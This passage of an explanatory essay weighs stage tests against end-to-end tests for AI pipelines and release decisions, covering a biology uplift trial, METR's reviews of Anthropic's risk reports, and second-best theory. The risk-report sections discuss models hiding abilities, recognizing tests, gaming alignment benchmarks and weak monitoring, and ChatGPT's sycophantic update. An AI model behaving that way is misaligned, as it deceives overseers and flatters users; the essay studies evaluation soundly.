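| Chance that a cleared model is dangerous | 2.4% | 5.3% |
| Best action if the test clears the model | Release | Hold |
| Expected cost with the best actions | 2.85 | 5 |

The strict test flags 17% of models and misses a dangerous one 2% of the time, so the expected loss is 5 × 0.17 + 100 × 0.02 = 2.85, which makes the test worth up to 2.15 to the developer. The lenient test is more accurate overall but worth nothing here, because even a model it clears has a 5.3% probability of being dangerous. That is just above the limit, so the developer should hold the model back whatever the result. A developer who followed the lenient test anyway would have an expected loss of 5.3, more than without testing. As with verifiers, overall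 accuracy is misleading here because one kind of case (safe models) is much more common than the other.

Which test is better depends on the starting probability that a model is dangerous, just as the better frost forecaster depended on the cost of protection. If only 1% of models are dangerous, a developer without a test should release, with an average loss of 1. The strict test lowers this loss to 0.74 and the lenient test to 0.57, because the strict test's extra false alarms now outweigh the extra dangerous models it catches. Above a starting probability of about 19%, a developer shouldn't release a model even if it passes the strict test.

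A test that has no value on its own can also be useful in combination with another. If the starting probability of danger is again 10% and the two tests make their errors independently, releasing only models that pass both reduces the expected loss from 2.85 to 1.94. Passing the strict test lowers the probability of danger to 2.4%, and an alarm from the lenient test then raises it to 55%, which is enough to change the decision. The benefit is smaller if both tests tend to miss the same dangerous models.

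### Knowledge tests and a trial with people

Developers and governments worry that a model could help untrained people misuse biology. A quick test is to ask the model questions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note that the leading models of 2025 already outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, planning and troubleshooting. They ran the largest randomized trial to date on whether this would translate into practical help for beginners.

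Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks in a real laboratory, over 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. The people who assessed the work didn't know which group it came from.

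The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), and the difference was not significant. A developer who had looked only at the question-and-answer results would probably have expected a large benefit. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted completion rates of 27% with language models and 12% without.

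Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the simplest of the three core tasks, 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the group with language models got that far. After seeing the results, they designed an analysis that pooled all five tasks, and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with language models. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes both a lower success rate and a doubled one.

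Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. In the release example, suppose the developer starts with a 10% probability that access doubles a beginner's odds and otherwise expects no effect. The chance of a non-significant result is 64% if the odds doubled and about 95% if nothing changed. That result alone therefore lowers the 10% to about 7%, which is still above the 5% limit. If only a tripling would be dangerous, and the developer starts with a 10% probability of that instead, the same result lowers it to about 3%, and the developer can release. The full results are more informative but mixed, since slightly fewer people finished the core tasks with language models and more got through the earlier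 steps.

Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap between the benchmarks and the trial. The first is that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, and an expert can spot a bad answer and ask a better question, which beginners often can't do. Beginners also need manual skills that are hard to learn from text, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The second is that the participants may have used the models badly. They had only four hours of training, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to a model. However, people who used the models more did no better on the one task where this could be checked.

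These reasons have different implications for a release decision. If people can't learn manual skill from text, the knowledge tests overstate the danger and will continue to until models can teach in some other way. If the participants asked the wrong questions, practice or a better interface could close the gap without any change to the model.

The trial is closer to the outcome of concern than a set of questions, but it isn't an end-to-end test. The experimenters supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as a whole project, which would tend to overstate what beginners could do outside the trial. The model was also tested with its safety classifiers switched off, whereas a public release normally includes them.

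The age of the models is a more serious limit. The trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out in February 2026, but by late 2026 developers were deciding about much stronger systems. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "seen concerning results in bio uplift trials". Amodei gave no figures there, so those trials can't be compared with this one, but the null result from 2025 is not enough to clear a 2026 model for release.

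Knowledge tests are still useful because they are quick. A model that answers questions on a subject poorly probably can't teach it, so a low score can clear the model without an eight-week trial. A high score doesn't establish that a model can teach the subject, as the trial shows. Once every new model scores above the experts, the test can't clear any of them, so it no longer helps with the decision.

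### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Tests of general ability can likewise fail to put an upper limit on what a model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that METR had never seen a public model solve, and METR couldn't use the tasks to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR based that judgment on the test, earlier trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

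Developers increasingly combine such evidence into a written argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains one about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The argument is much like what Kane asks of anyone who uses a test score. Its eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they have kept hidden, that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment that appears only in some contexts. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026.

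In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

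Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. Their agreement that the risk was low is a judgment that nobody can check against an outcome.

METR had reached a similarly mixed conclusion in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk that models could automate research. The report relied partly on a survey of people who used the model. METR found that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that one missing reply had been counted as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence from after the release, including its own tests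 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

A review with much more access followed in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The same evidence can therefore be good enough for one decision, such as whether to keep using a model, but not for another, such as whether to start preparing for the next level of risk.

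### Why a correct verdict doesn't vindicate the method

Independent reviewers' agreement with a developer's conclusions doesn't show that the developer's method works, because if most models are safe, a method that always finds the risk low will usually be right. Suppose a developer is equally likely to be using the strict test from the example or a rule that clears every model, and it correctly clears a safe model. The strict test clears 90% of safe models and the empty rule clears all of them, so the probability that the developer is using the strict test falls from 50% to 47%. After ten correct clearances in a row, it is 26%. The important difference between the two methods is how they respond to a dangerous model.

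A conclusion can also be right for reasons that won't last. In the table below, the risk is the product of three probabilities: that the model can cause a catastrophe, that it is misaligned if it can, and that the safeguards fail if both are true. The figures are invented, and neither Anthropic nor METR has used them.

| | Capable | Misaligned | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's estimate, current model | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
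| Reviewer's estimate, current model | 0.002 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Developer's estimate, stronger model | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.004 |
| Reviewer's estimate, stronger model | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |

The developer and the reviewer give the same estimate for the current model. For the stronger model, which both think is probably capable of causing a catastrophe, their estimates differ by a factor of 100. If the reviewer is right, the developer's method will be disastrously wrong about the next model, though it was correct about the current one. This is why it matters that METR attributed the low risk mainly to limited capabilities, which developers are working to increase.

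The developer can fairly reply that a release decision is about one model, and that the decision was correct. That doesn't justify using the method again, which a company that regularly publishes risk reports intends to do. Agreement from reviewers is also more reassuring when they can explain it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgments, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra finds it hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game them. Anthropic's report lists a related limitation, that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

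To show that a method works, evaluators have to measure how often it catches dangerous models, but developers have few confirmed examples. One option is to build models with known faults and see whether evaluators who haven't been told about the faults can find them. With only a few such models, the estimated catch rate is very uncertain. If the strict test's 80% came from catching eight of ten, the 95% interval would run from about 44% to 97%. In the release example, a test that clears 90% of safe models is useful only if it catches more than about 57% of dangerous ones. The interval extends below that threshold, so ten models wouldn't be enough to show that the test is useful. The estimate also assumes that accidental faults are as easy to find as deliberate ones.

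## The arguments for testing stages and for testing the whole

Developers have four main reasons to test stages separately. Stage tests take fewer resources, help find faults, let developers assess a component for pipelines that don't exist yet, and can warn of a harm before it happens. Only the arguments about resources and reuse depend on a stable ranking of components. The main argument for testing the whole pipeline is that stages interact, so improving one can make the final result worse.

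### Cost

Suppose a pipeline has four stages with five options for each. Testing every option separately takes 5 × 4 = 20 stage tests, while running every combination takes 5⁴ = 625 full runs. The cost argument has three premises:

1. A stage test takes far fewer resources than a full run.
2. The stage test ranks the best option for each stage first.
3. The best options for the separate stages make the best pipeline.

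The first premise is usually true, since a reward-model benchmark can take minutes while a training run can take weeks. Some stage tests need expensive labels from careful human markers, but developers can reuse those labels for later candidates.

The third premise follows from a stable ranking at every stage. If one option gives the best final result whatever the other stages are, switching to it never hurts, and four such switches lead to the best pipeline. But a developer who knows that the rankings are stable can also find the best pipeline with 17 full runs instead of 625. These are one baseline run, plus one run for each of the other four options at each stage. If the rankings aren't stable, neither the 20 stage tests nor the 17 full runs will reliably find the best pipeline. Stage testing therefore saves resources only because each test uses fewer of them than a full run, but it has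 to rely on the second premise, which often fails for reward models used in training.

Approximate stability may be enough to answer the objection that rankings are rarely perfectly stable. Suppose the final result is the sum of a separate contribution from each stage, plus an interaction that adds or subtracts at most $\delta$. Choosing the option with the largest contribution at each stage then gives a result within $2\delta$ of the best possible, by the same steps that gave the $2e$ limit for reward errors. If interactions never exceed half a point, the loss is at most one point. However, developers need full runs to estimate $\delta$.

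### Fault-finding, reuse and early warning

A bad final result doesn't show which stage caused it. Testing each stage can locate the fault if it lies within one stage and each stage has its own standard of correctness. The ranking of alternatives for a stage doesn't need to be stable, because the developer compares the stage with its standard, not with the alternatives.

Both conditions can fail. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fixes That Fail* that learned models rarely behave like ordinary software modules, because they have no explicit specification. A partial specification still helps. Nobody can fully specify good web text, but a deduplication step that keeps mostly advertisements is clearly faulty.

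The fault may also lie in a combination of stages that each pass their own tests. OpenAI described a likely case in May 2025, after an update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. Among other changes, the update altered how OpenAI used user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. To locate such a fault, developers have to test combinations of changes, and three changes give eight combinations, counting the version with none of them.

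The argument from reuse concerns components with many users. A company that publishes a reward model can't test it in pipelines that its customers haven't built, and Wu and colleagues note that thousands of models in a large system can depend on a single one. The company then has only a stage test, which can guide those customers' choices only if the ranking holds in their pipelines. The argument depends on a stable ranking even more than the cost argument does, because the publisher can't check the choice later with a full run. The lineage effect in RewardBench 2 is a good reason to doubt that rankings are stable across pipelines. To address this, a publisher can test the component in several deliberately different pipelines and report each result, which supports the weak isolation claim for similar pipelines.

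When the final result could be a serious accident, developers should test a stage for safety early rather than learn from the accident that it was unsafe. This argument assumes that the harm is hard to undo and that the test's warning is reliable enough to act on. The test must respond to danger in the candidate at hand, but it doesn't need to rank candidates. If releasing a dangerous model does 100 units of harm and holding back any model does 5, an alarm justifies holding back even if nine alarms in ten are false.

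One objection is that nobody can validate such a test, because a harm that developers prevent leaves no record. Developers can get some evidence by planting faults to see whether the test catches them, and by running the pipeline under containment and stopping before release. But a test that is good enough to justify holding back a model it flags may still miss too many dangerous models to justify releasing one it passes.

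### Interaction and the theory of the second best

The argument for end-to-end tests also has three premises: developers care about the final result, stages interact in ways that stage scores don't capture, and an end-to-end test measures the final result. Economists have a general theory about the second premise.

In an idealized economy, certain conditions, such as every price equaling marginal cost, together produce an efficient outcome. Lipsey and Lancaster showed in 1956 that meeting more of these conditions is not always an improvement, contrary to what economists had assumed. According to their theorem, as quoted in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008), if a constraint prevents one condition from being met, the others are "in general, no longer desirable".

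The proof is about optimization in general. Suppose we choose $x_1, \dots, x_n$ to maximize $F$ subject to a constraint $G = 0$. With subscripts for partial derivatives, the best choice satisfies $F_i/F_n = G_i/G_n$ for every $i$. Now suppose that something forces the first of these ratios to be wrong by a fixed factor. The conditions for the other variables become

$$\frac{F_i}{F_n} = \frac{\lambda G_i + \mu h_i}{\lambda G_n + \mu h_n},$$

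where $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are the multipliers for the two constraints, and $h_i$ measures how much changing $x_i$ affects the distorted condition. The old conditions generally remain correct only if the $h$ terms are zero or happen to be in the same proportion as the $G$ terms.

Lipsey's *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012) gives a numerical example with three equally important goods. One good has a fixed tax of 10% and another can't be taxed. The best tax on the remaining good is 4.6%, and abolishing any tax on it of up to 9.6% makes people worse off, because too many buyers then switch to it from the taxed good. If the fixed tax is 100%, the best tax on the remaining good is 26%, and abolishing any tax on it of up to 61% makes people worse off.

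A pipeline can behave the same way. In this invented example, the old training data makes answers too short and the old reward model favours long answers, so the two flaws partly cancel. The entries are final test scores.

| | Old training data | Repaired training data |
|---|---|---|
| Old reward model | 70 | 62 |
| Repaired reward model | 60 | 80 |

Each repair alone lowers the score, but the two together raise it by 10 points. A developer who relied on stage tests would correctly accept both repairs. A developer who relied on end-to-end tests and changed one stage at a time would reject both, and the score would stay at 70. The theory of the second best is therefore also an argument against end-to-end tests that change only one stage at a time.

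One objection to applying the theory of second best widely comes from Davis and Whinston, who argued in 1965 that the theory doesn't matter where parts of an economy are separable, meaning that they don't affect each other. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, agrees, but knows of few demonstrated cases of separability. Developers are better placed than economists to test for it, because they can run combinations of stages.

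Ng argued in 1977 that a policymaker who doesn't know how markets interact should still follow the ideal rules. He assumed that the best setting is equally likely to lie on either side of the ideal one, and that losses grow faster the further the policy is from the best setting. Moving away from the ideal then loses more on average than it gains. Lipsey replied that this reasoning assumes the market starts at its ideal setting. For a market that starts elsewhere, the same reasoning favours leaving it alone. Neither conclusion fits machine learning well, because developers know more about how their models interact than Ng's policymaker knows about markets. Wu and colleagues note that improving one model often improves the models that depend on it.

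The theorem is also narrower than its slogan. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, extends it beyond economics, but stresses that it assumes continuous variables and that some constraints give no reason to depart from the ideal elsewhere. Choosing among five reward models isn't a continuous problem, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. The invented table shows that the same thing can still happen, but how often it does is an empirical question.

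### A better part that made the system worse

Wu and colleagues found a real case in a system for detecting cars and pedestrians. One model estimates disparity, the shift in an object's position between two camera images, which gives the object's distance. Detectors then use these distances. Wu and colleagues changed the disparity model's training loss, which lowered its test error from 1.28 to 1.21, and then retrained the detectors on its output. The table shows average precision for three-dimensional detection, where higher is better.

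| Task and detector | Old disparity model | Improved model | Perfect disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |

The improved model was more accurate for nearby objects and less accurate for distant ones, and most cars are far away. The drops for cars are only about a point, so they could be partly chance, but one pedestrian detector lost almost 7 points.

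The pedestrian result had a different cause. The test covered only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparity model was better, but the detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose positions the new model made noisier. When Wu and colleagues removed the distant pedestrians from training, both detectors did better with the new disparity model than with the old one. The ranking of the two disparity models therefore depended on how the next stage was trained. However, for Point-RCNN, the new model with the reduced training data scored 34.2, no better than the original system's 34.4.

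Perfect disparity raised every result by at least 19 points. The stage test therefore correctly identified a very large improvement but failed on one of about 5%. This suggests that stage tests are more reliable when the difference between candidates is large, although what counts as large depends on the pipeline.

Such failures are easier to miss when separate teams work on different stages. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) criticizes the common assumption that a model with better scores after supervised fine-tuning will also be better after reinforcement learning. Teams have used that assumption to justify maximizing the fine-tuning score as a goal in itself.

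### The end-to-end argument in system design

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes a related principle in computer science about where to put checks. One of its examples is a program that copies a file from one computer to another. A disk, a processor, the network or the copying software could damage the file, so making the network perfectly reliable removes only one of these threats. Instead, the receiving computer can read the finished copy back from its disk and compute a checksum, a short number that almost always changes if the file does. If the checksum doesn't match the original's, the program tries again.

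The paper describes how programmers at MIT relied on lower-level checks in their network. The checks worked as designed, but they verified each packet only as it travelled between gateways, not while a gateway was storing it. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes in stored packets about once in every million bytes, which damaged source files of an operating system. The owners had to compare their files with old printed listings.

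Saltzer and colleagues conclude that lower-level checks are still useful. Suppose a network loses one message in 100. A file of 100 messages then arrives complete 37% of the time, but a file of 1,000 messages arrives complete only about once in 23,000 attempts. Checking and resending individual messages makes the transfer practical. These checks can be imperfect because the final check still guarantees correctness, so their value is the number of failed attempts they avoid.

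Two parts of this argument carry over well to machine learning. Passing every stage test doesn't establish that the pipeline works, and an imperfect stage test can be worthwhile if it prevents enough wasted runs. Other parts carry over badly:

- The file transfer has an almost perfect final check, because the original file defines the right answer. A trained model has no such original, and its final score may be misleading, as the gains from random rewards showed.
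- Trying again works when faults are rare and random. Training again with the same faulty reward model will usually reproduce the fault.
- Repeating a transfer takes little time, while repeating a training run can take weeks. Developers therefore have more reason to invest in checks lower down.

The first difference is a serious objection to the premise that end-to-end tests measure the final result. OpenAI, for example, uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, in its trials with small groups of users. The April 2025 update added a reward based on the same kind of rating. If users tend to approve of flattery, the reward encourages it and the trial counts it as success. Developers can add independent final measures, but each needs its own justification.

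### Small trial runs

A small trial run is an end-to-end test of a smaller pipeline. It identifies the right dataset only if the candidates rank in the same order at small and large scale, the differences between them exceed the noise, and the trial's settings do not favour one candidate.

Testing datasets on small models can save a lot of computing power. *DataDecide* trained models of 14 sizes on 25 datasets, with 100 tokens per parameter, so the computing power needed grows with the square of model size. A model with 150 million parameters needs about 2% as much as one with 1 billion. Training the smaller model on all 25 datasets therefore takes roughly half as much computing power as training the larger one once.

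These trials rank about 80% of pairs correctly, which is different from having an 80% chance of finding the best dataset. If small-scale and large-scale scores follow a joint normal distribution, 80% corresponds to a correlation of 0.81. The winning dataset would then have, on average, 81% of the best dataset's lead over the average dataset. Most of the errors would involve datasets with similar scores, which often include the leading candidates.

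How well a trial works also depends on the benchmark. Results on ARC Easy could be predicted with about a hundred-thousandth of the full computing power, while results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were barely predictable until the full run was nearly complete. Small models often can't solve coding problems at all, so their accuracy is almost useless for prediction. Using the probability they assigned to correct solutions instead raised decision accuracy on two coding benchmarks from near chance to about 80%. The same change didn't help predict accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks.

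*DataDecide* tested eight methods that extrapolate a trend from models of several sizes, which could in principle predict when one dataset will overtake another. None of them chose between datasets better than comparing models of a single small size, given the same computing power. The trends often crossed, but *DataDecide* found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. For some datasets, the standard deviation between repeated runs of the 1-billion-parameter model was as high as 2 points of accuracy.

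Wang and colleagues explain why the learning rate $\eta$ can reverse a ranking. After one training step, the validation loss changes by approximately

$$-\eta\, a + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 h,$$

where $a$ measures how well the training gradient aligns with the validation gradient and $h$ is the curvature of the validation loss along the step. Take an invented dataset A with $a = 1$ and $h = 100$, and a dataset B with $a = 0.8$ and $h = 20$. At $\eta = 0.001$, A lowers the loss more, by 0.00095 compared with 0.00079. At $\eta = 0.01$, B does, by 0.007 compared with 0.005. A tiny learning rate removes the effect of curvature and ranks the datasets by alignment.

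This helps only if alignment predicts how good each dataset is once developers have tuned the large model for it. In experiments with 23 datasets and three kinds of small model, the rank correlation with the tuned large model was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at small enough ones. Wang and colleagues also measured regret, the performance lost by taking only the trial's top few datasets to full scale and keeping the best. Regret could exceed 0.25 in validation loss when learning rates were standard and few datasets went to full scale, but it was consistently much smaller with tiny rates.

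The 80% and the 0.92 aren't directly comparable, because *DataDecide* didn't tune the large models separately for each dataset. Neither study went beyond about 1 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues tested only a single pass over the data. The reversal in which unfiltered text overtook filtered text appeared when models trained on the same text many times, so neither result shows that a small trial would have predicted it.

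### Other compromises

On-policy stage tests work if the policy's answers include the kinds of mistakes that training will later exploit, and if the developer can grade those answers reliably. A single test before training may not meet the first condition. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, switching to the starting policy's own answers barely improved the prediction of PPO results. Repeating the test during training is better, but the run has already started by then, so this is more useful for deciding when to stop than for choosing between reward models.

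Another compromise is to calibrate a stage test against a few full runs, as Frick and colleagues did with their reward-model benchmark. The developer runs several candidates through the whole pipeline, finds a quick test that predicts the results, and uses it for later candidates. This works if the later candidates and pipelines resemble those in the calibration, and if the agreement isn't a coincidence. With nine full runs, the best of 20 independent tests with no predictive value would more often than not have a correlation above 0.6 with the results. The developer should therefore reserve some full runs to check the chosen test. New kinds of candidates also require new full runs, because a test calibrated on reward models from one lineage, for instance, may fail on those from another.

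The least demanding compromise is to use stage tests only to reject candidates. The test then doesn't have to rank the candidates that pass, as long as it rejects few that would have done well in the full pipeline. Suppose there are 20 candidates, a stage test takes 1 unit of compute and a full run takes 100. If the test rejects 12 candidates, the total compute falls from 2,000 units to 820. If the test has a 5% chance of rejecting the best candidate, the developer can decide whether the saving is worth that risk.

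The evidence for this use is better than for ranking, but mixed. In the RewardBench 2 training experiment, rejecting the three reward models with very low scores would have saved training runs without losing a good candidate, but the three with the highest scores would have passed, and they were also poor choices. In the experiment with personalized rewards, training with the least accurate of six reward models produced the second-best policy, so a strict threshold would have discarded a good candidate. A component whose flaw cancels another stage's flaw could also fail the test despite being useful in the current pipeline.

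A developer who never runs rejected candidates won't discover such mistakes. Running a few randomly chosen rejects through the full pipeline gives an estimate of how often the test is wrong. If 20 randomly chosen rejects all do badly, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of rejected candidates would have done well.
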